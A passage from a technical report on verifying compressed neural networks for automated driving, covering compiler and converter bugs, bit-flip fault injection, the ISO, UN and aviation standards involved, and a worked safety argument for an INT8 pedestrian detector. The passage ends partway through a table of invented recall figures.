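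They also converted real and randomly generated networks and compared the outputs before and after. Of about 2,600 conversions of real networks that ran, 20 gave different outputs, as did 320 of 1,244 conversions of generated networks. The threshold for a difference was 0.0000001, smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1, so some of these differences may be harmless rounding. But 312 of the 320 generated networks whose outputs changed contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in a correctly converted one, which suggests that unusual combinations of operations cause real errors. Driving networks with uncommon layers may therefore be at greater risk than standard classifiers.

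Compilers have similar problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 116 confirmed bugs that gave wrong outputs without a crash or warning. Of these, 44 arose in translating individual operations, 39 in managing memory and 23 in recording the network's structure. In one example, a small program should have output 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over six runs but gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler reused outdated code. The first four outputs were correct, so a test of four runs would have missed the bug. Perception software that carries information from one frame to the next could fail in the same way, so engineers should test it on long recordings as well as single images.

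*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports 25 bugs from automated testing of three compilers. In one of these bugs, the compiler treated the sum of a set of probabilities as exactly 1. In floating point the sum can be slightly less than 1, so a later step that rounds down should sometimes give 0, but the compiled program always gave 1.

| Source | Software | Bugs | Wrong output without a crash |
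|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues | Two converters to ONNX | 200 | 65 (33%) |
| Earlier study cited by Li and colleagues | Several compilers | 575 | 151 (26%) |
| Li and colleagues, high-priority reports only | PyTorch compiler | 138 | 57 (41%) |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 10 (40%) |

These shares don't measure how likely a particular conversion is to go wrong. Users probably report crashes more often than subtle errors, so the true share of silent bugs may be higher. When Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on a set of silent bugs, the tools together found only about a third of them.

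Many compiler bugs come from the optimizations that make a network faster. *NNSmith* (2022) found 43 bugs in the parts of ONNX Runtime, TVM and TensorRT that rewrite networks, and of the 27 that developers had fixed, 21 were in optimizations. Comparing a network's outputs with optimizations on and off is therefore a useful test. Chip makers' own compilers have bugs too. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) describes a SophGo compiler that overwrote the input to a cosine calculation and so gave wrong results. Updates can also introduce bugs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) reports 23 previously unknown bugs in later releases of the compilers it covers, 15 of them confirmed.

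All of these counts are for general-purpose software, so they may not apply to software that a chip maker has had certified for safety use. AMD's guide does not claim that its software is certified. Certification could reduce the risk of bugs in the tool, which would help meet the standards' requirements for confidence in tools, but it would not show that a quantized network still detects the same pedestrians as the original.

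Someone who tampers with a network can also make unwanted behaviour appear only after compression, so testing the network before compression is not enough.

### What one flipped bit does

A correctly compiled network can still produce wrong outputs if the hardware changes its stored numbers. Radiation, voltage disturbances and ageing can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back, usually without stopping the program. The effect of a flipped bit depends on the number format.

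A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets its power of two, and 23 for the remaining digits. An INT8 weight with a scale of 0.01 stores 0.5 as the code 50. Flipping one bit of a weight of 0.5 has these effects:

| Flipped bit | 32-bit floating point | INT8, scale 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit | 0.50000006 | 0.51 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.78 |
| Highest of the other bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.14 |

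In floating point, one of the 32 possible flips makes this weight astronomically large. The others change it by at most 1, and more than half of them change it by less than 0.01. In INT8, every flip changes the weight by between 0.01 and 1.28, and a quarter of them change it by at least 0.64. A moderate error in INT8 is therefore more likely than an enormous one in floating point.

This may explain why published claims conflict. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) argues that the scale of an INT8 network prevents one flip from dominating a layer. *BitFlipScope* (2025) states that a flip in an 8-bit language model causes a larger change because each weight has fewer bits. Moderate errors are also harder to detect. A simple range check can catch a weight of 10³⁸, but a corrupted INT8 weight is still a valid INT8 value.

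The effect of a bit flip also depends on the original value. In the floating-point value 3.0, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the value almost zero instead of enormous. *TreeFI* (2026) measured this dependence in a small image classifier, where flipping the same bit barely changed accuracy for some values and sharply reduced it for others.

### Fault-injection experiments

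In a fault-injection experiment, engineers deliberately corrupt a network's numbers and measure the effect. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues did this at Chalmers University of Technology with three small networks, two for handwritten digits and one, CaffeNet, for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They flipped one random bit in a chosen layer, measured accuracy, and averaged the drop over 1,000 tests. Some versions of the networks also used clustering, in which a layer's weights share a short list of values and memory holds only an index for each weight.

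| Version of CaffeNet | Weight memory compared with the original | Average accuracy drop in the worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, with or without pruning and clustering | 1 to 1/37 | 0.53 points |
| INT8 | 1/4 | 10.39 points |
| INT8 and pruned | 1/34 | 40.50 points |
| INT8, pruned and clustered | 1/42 | 13.56 points |

Pruning did no visible harm in 32-bit networks but greatly increased the damage from faults in INT8 ones. One possible reason is that pruning removed 88% of the weights, so each remaining weight matters more. Clustering seemed to help, but Ribes and colleagues assumed that the short list of shared values was in protected memory, so they injected no faults there. The last layer was often the most sensitive. They suggest that ReLU can hide errors in earlier layers by setting negative values to zero, but no ReLU follows the last layer.

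The 40.50-point drop seems too large for bit flips in ordinary 8-bit weights. Half of all flips affect the four lowest bits and move a weight by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which should barely affect accuracy. The pruned INT8 network started at 78.2% accuracy, and guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Even if every flip in the upper four bits reduced the network to guessing, the average drop would be only about 34 points. The simulated faults may therefore have been larger than a real flip in an INT8 weight. The study supports the claim that compression can raise sensitivity, but its figures are a poor basis for estimating the risk in a vehicle.

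The experiments also give each network one fault, whatever its size, but in a vehicle a smaller network occupies less memory and so receives fewer random bit flips. The INT8 version of CaffeNet would receive a quarter as many as the 32-bit version, which would not make up for an average drop about 20 times as large. The most compressed version would receive about one forty-second as many, which might be few enough to compensate. Compression can therefore raise the damage per flip and still lower the expected damage per hour of driving. Ribes and colleagues conclude that quantized networks need protection against memory faults and that 32-bit networks do not.

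*Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin, tested a network closer to those in vehicles. The network, YOLOP, detects objects and marks the drivable area and lane lines. Munir corrupted its weights in five spatial patterns, including single points, whole rows and a scattered pattern called "shattered glass". For each pattern, he ran 385 of 204,000 possible configurations, enough to estimate the share of unusable outputs to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A failure that occurs in one configuration in a thousand would probably not have appeared in a sample of that size.

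Row and shattered-glass faults did much more damage than single-point faults. Lane lines were the most sensitive output, while detection confidence was comparatively robust, so engineers who monitored only confidence could miss a fault that had shifted the lane lines. The thesis does not compare compressed and uncompressed networks, and its faults were mainly random noise added to the weights, with bit flips as a secondary method. Its results are therefore more useful for choosing which outputs to monitor than for judging the effect of compression.

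Single-fault tests also don't show how errors accumulate. A flipped weight stays wrong until the software reloads it, and further flips add to the damage. Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, point out that existing studies reveal little about how accumulated flips lead to wrong predictions when weights are stored as they are on a real device. Their tool injects flips directly into the program that runs on the processor. Engineers can limit accumulation by reloading the weights regularly, or by storing a checksum for each group of weights and checking it while the network runs. The RADAR method, described in *The Weight of a Bit*, needs only two extra bits per group.

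## What the standards and regulations ask for

A flipped bit, a compiler bug and a loss of accuracy from quantization can all make a vehicle fail to detect a pedestrian, but they do not all fall under the same safety standard. ISO 26262 covers faults, in which the vehicle's electronics or software do not work as intended. ISO 21448 covers harm from a function that works as intended but is not good enough. Neither contains requirements specific to networks changed after training, so how they apply to a compressed network is mostly a matter of interpretation.

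Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Car makers and their suppliers generally follow both standards, partly because courts and approval authorities may treat them as a measure of good engineering.

### Faults under ISO 26262

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third edition is in preparation. The standard distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a bit flip, from systematic faults, such as a software bug that recurs whenever the same conditions arise. It does not cover machine learning, so it has no rules on pruning or quantizing a network.

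Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They rate each one for how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how hard it is for anyone involved to avoid that harm. The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Suppose a driverless city vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian. The injury can be fatal, the situation is common and nobody on board can step in, so the hazard gets ASIL D. Compressing the network does not change this level, because it depends on the hazard and not on how engineers build the function.

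For ASIL D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. This target covers only random hardware failures, so a compressed network can meet it and still be unsafe, for example by missing 5% of pedestrians on faultless hardware. But compression does affect the hardware analysis. Ribes and colleagues found that one flipped bit did far more damage to an INT8 network than to its 32-bit version, so an analysis of memory faults in the baseline network is a poor guide to the compressed one.

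ISO 26262 also requires engineers to analyse the impact of a change before making it and to repeat any verification the change affects. Compressing a network after testing it is such a change.

### Back-to-back tests of models and code

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, recommends back-to-back comparison between a model and its code as one method for verifying software units at ASIL A and B, and highly recommends it at ASIL C and D. The model is typically a diagram of a control function, and engineers generate the code from it automatically. They run both on the same inputs, and the outputs should match apart from small rounding differences.

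For a neural network, the closest equivalent is to compare the quantized network on the development computer with the compiled network on the vehicle's chip. Both should compute the same thing, so any sizeable difference points to a fault. Differences between the baseline network and the quantized one are expected, because quantization changes the outputs by design, and the standard has no rule for how many changed detections are acceptable. A developer could therefore carry out the recommended comparison without learning which pedestrians the network stopped detecting when its numbers were reduced from 32 bits to 8.

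When engineers run tests on something other than the target hardware, Part 6 also requires them to analyse how the test environment differs from the real one and to use that analysis to plan further tests on the target hardware. This matters particularly for INT8 networks, because the same quantized file can give different outputs on different processors, as Shin found.

### Confidence in tools

Pruning tools, quantizers, converters and compilers all alter the network that ends up in the vehicle, and as the previous section described, they can introduce errors without warning. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, engineers assess whether a malfunction in each software tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch that error.

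The two ratings determine the tool confidence level. A tool is at level 1, and needs no qualification, if it can do no harm or if later checks would very probably catch its errors. At levels 2 and 3, the developer has to qualify the tool, for instance by testing it systematically, assessing how its maker developed it, or showing that it has worked reliably in comparable projects.

A neural network compiler can introduce errors, so its tool confidence level depends on how well later checks would catch them. A team that compares individual detections on the vehicle's chip across every relevant slice of the test data has a reasonable case for level 1. If the team checks only that average accuracy has dropped by less than one point, a bug that affects a rare combination of operations could go undetected, and level 3 would be the prudent rating. Thorough back-to-back tests can therefore reduce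 the work of qualifying tools.

Tool qualification addresses only the risk that a tool malfunctions. A quantizer that rounds every weight as its manual describes has not malfunctioned, even if the detector then misses cyclists.

### Insufficient performance under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies where a system has to understand its surroundings from sensor data, and it deals with incomplete specifications and with systems that perform too poorly in some situations. A triggering condition is an event or condition that exposes either shortcoming, such as low sun or a dark coat at night.

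The table divides the possible failures of one INT8 pedestrian detector between the two standards.

| Why the detector misses a pedestrian | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit in a stored weight | ISO 26262 | Random hardware fault |
| The compiler reuses outdated code | ISO 26262 | Systematic fault |
| A configuration file gives the wrong scale for one layer | ISO 26262 | Systematic fault |
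| Rounding lowers the confidence for people in dark coats from 0.52 to 0.48, below the threshold | ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance |
| The requirements never mentioned people in wheelchairs | ISO 21448 | Incomplete specification |
| The calibration images include no night scenes | Either | Depends on what the plan required |

The last row shows that the boundary can be unclear. If the plan called for night scenes and an engineer left them out, the network contains a systematic fault. If the plan called only for 1,000 typical images and everyone followed it, the detector is still inadequate at night, but the problem falls under ISO 21448. The pedestrian is in the same danger in both cases, so a developer who applies only one of the standards leaves a gap.

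ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably rare or harmless, and to search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think that few remain. Compression can make a known safe scenario hazardous. If the baseline network handled the scenario without trouble, the developer has no reason to re-examine it unless a back-to-back test shows that the compressed network fails there. The standard can therefore be read as requiring the developer to repeat the search for triggering conditions on the compressed network.

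The same applies to test driving. If a vehicle with the baseline network drives 30,000 hours without a hazardous event, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once in 10,000 hours, provided the driving is representative. That claim covers only the baseline network. To reuse those hours for the compressed network, the developer needs separate evidence that compression did not make hazardous events more likely.

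### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to addressing the problem. It adapts and extends both earlier standards to cover AI in road vehicles. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so every row of the table above falls within its scope. A publicly available specification (PAS) has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO marked this one for revision in February 2026.

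The ISO document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence, for each project. It does not prescribe how accurate a network must be because, according to ISO, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for such detailed requirements. It also leaves hazard analysis to the other standards and does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

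ISO publishes the list of contents, and several headings are directly relevant to a network that changes after training. The last column of this table is an interpretation of those headings.

| Clause | Heading | What a developer could reasonably take from it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5.4 | Restricting the occurrence of AI output insufficiencies | Limit specific kinds of error, such as missed pedestrians at close range |
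| 9.5.5 | Metrics, measurements and threshold design | Fix scores, slices and margins before compressing |
| 12.5.2 | AI component testing | Test the compressed network as well as the baseline network |
| 12.5.4 | AI system integration and verification | Test again after compilation, on the vehicle's chip |
| 14.8.3 | AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment | Treat a newly compressed version for vehicles already on the road as a new release |
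| 15.4 and 15.5 | Confidence in AI development frameworks and in tools | Assess pruning, quantization and conversion software |
| Annex B | Example assurance argument structure | Record which version of the network each piece of evidence comes from |

None of these headings mentions compression. A longer list of contents in ISO's draft of August 2024 comes closer. There, Annex G has a part on the "target execution environment", meaning the hardware and software on which the network will run. It contains four items:

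- demonstrating AI safety within that environment
- optimizing parameters and architectural parts of AI components
- knowledge distillation
- "Analysis for differences"

Distillation is thus the only compression method that the headings name. Optimizing parameters and optimizing architectural parts most naturally include quantization and structured pruning, respectively. The analysis for differences presumably compares the network before and after such a step. The heading doesn't specify whether to compare averages or individual detections, and only the second would reveal the night-time losses in the earlier example. Annex G is also informative, which in ISO's terminology means that it gives guidance and sets no requirements, so a developer can conform to the document without following the annex.

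### Guidance that names compression

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), mentions pruning, quantization and distillation by name. It covers AI in safety functions in any industry and, as a technical report, contains only advice. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

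The report treats all three compression methods like any other modification to a system, which calls for careful analysis of the risk of lost performance. It does not specify how to measure that loss or how much is acceptable, and it includes no instruction to check individual objects or slices.

The advice appears in a chapter on making AI components more reliable, which is unusual because compression is usually meant to save memory and time. One reason is security, since someone who tampers with the training data can plant behaviour in neurons that stay inactive on normal inputs. As a defence, the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition describes running clean inputs through the trained network, removing the neurons with low activation and testing again, repeating the process as needed. This also lowers the chance of discovering unwanted behaviour only when the system is in use.

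The same procedure could also delete useful neurons, a risk that the report does not discuss at that point. For example, a neuron that responds only to wheelchairs will, like a planted one, be inactive on most ordinary street scenes. To prevent its deletion, both the clean inputs and the retest would have to include wheelchairs. In an annex, the report does use a person in a wheelchair to illustrate how hard it is to define every kind of pedestrian that a system must detect.

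The report's advice on statistics is more useful for acceptance tests. It suggests including more rare but dangerous events in the test data, so that their share reflects their risk rather than their frequency. In the earlier invented example, the loss of recall for pedestrians at night barely showed in overall recall because they made up only 4% of the test set. If they made up 40%, overall recall would fall by 3.8 points, and the network would fail an acceptance test with a one-point margin. The report also warns that such statistics depend on test data that sufficiently resemble the data met in use.

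ISO and IEC started work on a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, to turn this advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. Another ISO/IEC draft, *Artificial intelligence* (DTS 42119-3, 2025), covers formal methods, simulation and statistical evaluation, including measures of confidence calibration. It notes that software updates to an AI system can affect the conditions under which developers carry out or repeat such analyses. It reached the final draft stage but went back to the committee in October 2025.

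BSI, the British standards body, has listed a planned standard on compression itself, which it calls "AI lightweight modelling". The standard would cover the process from analysing requirements to assessing the finished model. Its measures include accuracy, adaptability, speed, latency, cost and energy use. These are useful for fitting a network on a chip, but a compressed network could have high average accuracy and still fail in new and dangerous ways.

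### Standards for the whole vehicle

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of an automated driving system as a whole, including its design, verification and validation. According to ISO, its Annex B applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A developer who follows the annex would therefore face the same general expectations for AI components and have the same freedom in how to satisfy them.

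UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of tests and pass marks largely to the developer. The developer must also keep the safety case up to date as the product changes, so after compressing a network they must re-examine every claim that relies on tests of the baseline. The standard alone would not determine whether a churn of 3% is acceptable, but an assessor could fairly object if the developer had never measured it.

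Much of the evidence for such a safety case comes from simulation, and until recently there was no agreed international way to judge whether a simulator is good enough. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the release of ISO/PAS 34506, work led by researchers at the University of Warwick and Transport Canada. The document sets out how to qualify a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how the developer uses it.

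The third level seems the most relevant to compression. Rendered images with too little camera noise can hide damage from compression (see the section on simulation), so a simulator that is good enough for the baseline network may not be good enough for the compressed one. This suggests that a developer should check the simulator again before relying on its existing qualification to test the compressed network.

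### Binding rules for road vehicles

The United Nations recently adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 serves countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose members include countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Highways News reports that both require robust safety evidence from a combination of simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that manufacturers must show their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506 can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

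Rules at this level concern the driving system, not the number format of one of its networks. The vehicle runs the compressed network on the road, so the evidence has to be about that network. If a manufacturer simulates millions of kilometres with a 32-bit detector on a server because the INT8 version runs only on the vehicle's chip, it has tested a slightly different system from the one in the vehicle.

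The older UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. It requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying the software versions in each vehicle type and for assessing whether an update affects any approved system. A network's weights and scales are part of its software, so a version that differs only in being quantized with new calibration images still has to go through this process. The work is justified, since *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found that new calibration images alone can change which errors a network makes.

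The EU's AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. It classes many safety components as high-risk and requires risk management, good training data, technical records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness for them. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to products covered by certain existing laws, including the one on vehicle type approval, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act does not mention pruning or quantization.

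In June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The second date does not by itself set a deadline for a pedestrian detector in a car, because the rules reach cars indirectly, through type approval. The manufacturer has to watch for changes to the type-approval rules instead.

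### How aviation treats the same step

Aviation guidance explicitly covers the step from a trained network to the version that runs on board. Engineers often draw development as a V, which leads down from requirements to details and back up through tests. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, and the company Daedalean developed a W-shaped version for machine learning. In the first half of the W, developers design, train and verify the model. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

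In its concept paper on machine learning applications that assist people or work with them, EASA expects developers to verify that converting and optimizing a trained model has not harmed the properties they established before. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been drafting a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the standard's main aim for implementation is semantics preservation, which means that the network on the final hardware keeps the meaning of the trained one.

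Neither text is binding yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and that comments closed in March, but that the agency had not yet responded to them as of September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also issued a new version of its concept paper, which now also covers more advanced automation.

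ED-324 is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development.

### When the copy is not exact

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, gives the most detailed account of what these texts mean in practice. The draft standard places a written description of the model between the two halves of the W. This description must unambiguously define every operation and how the operations combine, and it leaves out everything that matters only for training. If the network on board preserves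 the meaning of the description, the developer does not have to repeat the verification done in the first half.

"Meaning" can be more or less strict, and Valot and colleagues propose four levels:

- **SL0** describes the network in ordinary mathematics, with real numbers.
- **SL1** adds the number formats, such as 32-bit floating point or INT8, and what happens when a result is too large for the format.
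- **SL2** adds the order of every single addition and multiplication, and the formulas that approximate functions such as the exponential.
- **SL3** adds the registers and arithmetic units that carry out each operation, and the rounding rule. Two networks that match at this level give identical outputs, bit for bit.

An exact match takes a lot of effort, because developers would have to work out precisely how the training software computes each operation and reproduce those computations on the aircraft's computer. The result would be valid for only one version of that software. Alternatively, developers could accept a difference and repeat every test from the first half on the finished system.

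Valot and colleagues suggest a middle way, in which the trained network has to beat each requirement by enough to absorb the difference. Suppose a requirement limits an error measure M to at most R. On the test data, the outputs of the trained and the implemented network differ by at most ε. The developer calculates an allowance g, the most that a difference of ε could add to M. Then

if M(trained) ≤ R − g, it follows that M(implemented) ≤ R

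In a hypothetical example, a network estimates the distance to another aircraft, and its average absolute error must not exceed 20 metres. The trained network's average error is 17 metres. If the INT8 version never differs from it by more than 2 metres on the test data, the INT8 version's average error is at most 19 metres, which meets the requirement. If the two differ by up to 4 metres, the average error could be as high as 21 metres. The INT8 version may still meet the requirement, but its developer has to show this by testing it against the true distances.

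For a classifier, the allowance covers the correct answers that a change of ε in the scores could overturn. Suppose a network classifies 95.0% of 10,000 signs correctly, the requirement is 94%, and quantization changes each score by at most 0.1. An answer can change only if its score leads the next highest by 0.2 or less. If 60 of the correct answers have a lead that small, accuracy is still at least 94.4%. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that all 60 become wrong and that no wrong answers become correct.

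The published allowance for the mean squared error, ε² + 2ε × |bias|, appears to be too small. The bias is the average signed error. Suppose the trained network is 1 metre too high on one input and 1 metre too low on another. Its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 1. If each error grows by 0.1 metres in the implemented network, the mean squared error rises to 1.21. The formula allows for an increase of 0.01, but the actual increase is 0.21. Replacing |bias| with the average absolute error gives the correct 0.21 here and is safe in general.

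Valot and colleagues tried the approach on several industrial networks and found that implementations could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers or on embedded hardware. It has an advantage over the acceptance tests common for road vehicles because ε is the largest difference on any test input, not an average. But it protects only the measures the developer has chosen. In the sign example, all 60 doubtful answers could be stop signs at night, and the 94% requirement would still hold. A separate requirement for stop signs at night would cover this case.

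Quantization fits this scheme as a difference at SL1. Pruning fits less well, because deleting channels changes the mathematical function the network computes, so the network departs from the description even at SL0. The natural solution is to prune first and put the pruned network through the whole first half of the W, so that it becomes the trained model that the implementation must preserve. Detectors are also difficult, because the method compares lists of fixed length and a detector's list of boxes can grow or shrink. A developer would have to compare the raw scores from before the confidence threshold.

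Road-vehicle engineers could borrow the method, but the aviation texts offer no precedent for approving a function as critical as pedestrian detection in a driverless car, where a failure can kill someone. As Valot and colleagues describe them, both EASA's guidance and the draft of ED-324 are limited to functions whose failure would have "minor" or "major" consequences. These are the two mildest of the four aviation classes that carry safety requirements, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

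## Building the safety argument for a compressed network

No road-vehicle standard prescribes how to argue that a compressed network is safe, so developers have to construct the argument themselves. Their main choice is whether to test the compressed network from scratch or build on the evidence they already have about the uncompressed baseline.

### Fresh validation or reused evidence

In fresh validation, the developer claims that the compressed network meets every safety requirement and supports this only with tests of that network on the vehicle's chip. These tests are the most direct evidence because only the compressed network will drive the vehicle. The claim doesn't depend on the uncompressed baseline being good or on the two networks being alike, so engineers can use distillation or extensive fine-tuning.

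The drawback is that every new build needs the full set of tests. If part of the claim rests on 30,000 hours of driving without a hazardous event, as in the earlier example, those hours must be driven again. A fleet of 100 test vehicles driving eight hours a day would need more than five weeks to do so. Fresh validation can also miss failures that nobody wrote a requirement for. A detector could meet a 98% recall requirement at night while missing every wheelchair user, because few of them appear in the test data. Comparing the detector with the baseline would have exposed this failure if the baseline found them.

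A developer who reuses evidence from the baseline network claims that the baseline is acceptably safe and that compression did not make it less safe. Comparing the two networks takes little effort, since engineers can run both on any recording and need labels only where the outputs differ. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, lists comparison with an existing system as one source of criteria for acceptable risk, although it refers to whole systems rather than to networks within them.

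How much evidence carries over depends on whether the developer kept the sensor recordings from the 30,000 hours. If engineers replay them through the compressed network and find no difference that would have changed how the vehicle drove, the result of fewer than one hazardous event in 10,000 hours also applies to the compressed network. If the recordings are gone and the comparison uses another 30,000 hours, the developer has to allow for both the baseline's own failures and new ones. Each could occur up to once in 10,000 hours, so the claim weakens to fewer than one event in 5,000 hours, and the confidence falls from 95% to 90%. Replay also stops being informative once a difference would have made the vehicle brake or steer differently, so engineers have to continue those cases in simulation.

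Comparing a compressed network with its uncompressed baseline supports a safety argument only if the baseline is safe. If the baseline misses 6% of partly hidden pedestrians, a compressed network can match it closely and be just as dangerous. The comparison can also fail if it allows a small average drop in performance and the extra errors mostly involve people directly ahead of the vehicle.

It is sensible to require both an absolute level of performance and a limit on the loss from compression. The absolute requirement exposes an original network that was already inadequate, while comparing the compressed network with the original can reveal new failures that the requirements don't cover. Doing both takes less work than two full validations because the checks can use the same test runs.

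### What AMLAS and KI Absicherung cover

AMLAS divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the network, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the assurance argument. None of its 17 activities deals specifically with compression. Hawkins and colleagues come closest when they say that developers may need a different model if a network is too demanding for its hardware.

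Engineers therefore choose between these strategies, perhaps without noticing, when they decide at which stage to compress the network. If they compress it during the training stage, the verification stage tests the compressed network, which amounts to fresh validation. If they compress it during deployment, the verification results come from the uncompressed network, and the developer is reusing evidence. AMLAS includes a claim that the test platform sufficiently represents the vehicle's platform, but Hawkins and colleagues leave it to the developer to support that claim.

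*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process has 34 evidence items. By this report's count from the AMLAS list, ten of them depend on the exact network: the model, its development log, the internal test results, the verification results and log, the record of erroneous behaviour, the integration test results, and the three arguments built on them. A developer who compresses the network late has to redo or re-examine at least those ten, but can keep the hazard analysis and most of the requirements.

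KI Absicherung, a German project on the safety of AI functions in highly automated driving, used pedestrian detection in single camera or lidar frames as its test case. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview from the supplier Continental, uses the project as background and describes an assurance case for a specific operational design domain. Schwalbe mentions pruning only once, as an example of processing after training, and does not mention quantization. The overview also lists differential testing, in which engineers run several networks on the same input and look for disagreements. This is essentially a back-to-back test, but Schwalbe does not connect it with compression.

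The same overview lists inefficiency as a safety concern, along with unreliable confidence, brittleness and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. Compression makes a network more efficient but can worsen the other three problems, so the safety argument has to cover them again for the compressed network.

Schwalbe also asks whether a method of gathering evidence is appropriate, known to work and correctly applied. A test of average accuracy is easy to apply correctly, but it is not an appropriate way to support a claim about new dangerous misses.

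### A worked argument for an INT8 detector

A hypothetical driverless car travels at up to 50 km/h in a city, by day and night, with an INT8 pedestrian detector. The developer's main claim is that this build of the detector, on this chip, finds pedestrians well enough for the car to meet its safety requirements. The table breaks the claim into parts. Steps marked "Published" are included in AMLAS for neural networks in general. Steps marked "Inference" follow from the experiments and statistics described earlier and are not AMLAS activities.

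| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are strict enough | Hazard analysis, stopping distances, expert review | A dangerous situation that no slice covers | Published |
| The network finds enough pedestrians in every slice | Recall per slice on data the developers have not seen | Wrong labels or too few pedestrians | Published |
| Compression has made no slice much worse | Item-by-item comparison against margins declared beforehand | A loss that may exceed the margin | Inference |
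| The new misses are not especially dangerous | Review of every newly missed person | A common feature, such as a wheelchair | Inference |
| Detection holds up in poor conditions | Stress tests with noise, blur and low light | Camera noise unlike the simulated noise | Published; comparing both networks is inference |
| The car reacts in time | Closed-loop tests of the same scenes with both networks | A simulator that renders images too cleanly | Published; comparing both networks is inference |
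| The results apply to the car | The same tests on the chip, with the final build | A later change to the build or the chip | Published as a claim; the method is inference |
| The pass marks did not follow from the results | A decision rule dated before the first test | Altered margins or repeated attempts | Inference |

**Requirements.** AMLAS starts from what the vehicle must do, such as identifying pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead, and turns this into measurable properties of the network. In the example, a pedestrian counts as found if the detector reports them within 0.3 seconds of coming into view. With another 0.3 seconds before braking starts, the car stops in about 20 metres, so the strictest requirements apply to people less than 30 metres away. All frames showing the same pedestrian count as one item.

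**Slices and margins.** These results for 22,000 pedestrians are invented. The limits apply to the figures in brackets, which are the conservative bounds of one-sided 95% confidence intervals.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Required recall | Measured recall | Allowed loss (points) | Measured loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, under 30 m, day | 10,000 | 99% | 99.6% (99.5%) | 0.5 | 0.02 (0.1) |
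| In the open, under 30 m, night | 4,000 | 98% | 98.7% (98.4%) | 1 | 0.3 (0.5) |
| Partly hidden, under 30 m | 2,000 | 95% | 94.5% (93.7%) | 1 | −0.5 (0.1) |
| 30 to 60 m | 6,000 | 90% | 92.7% (92.1%) | 2 | 2.3 (2.8) |

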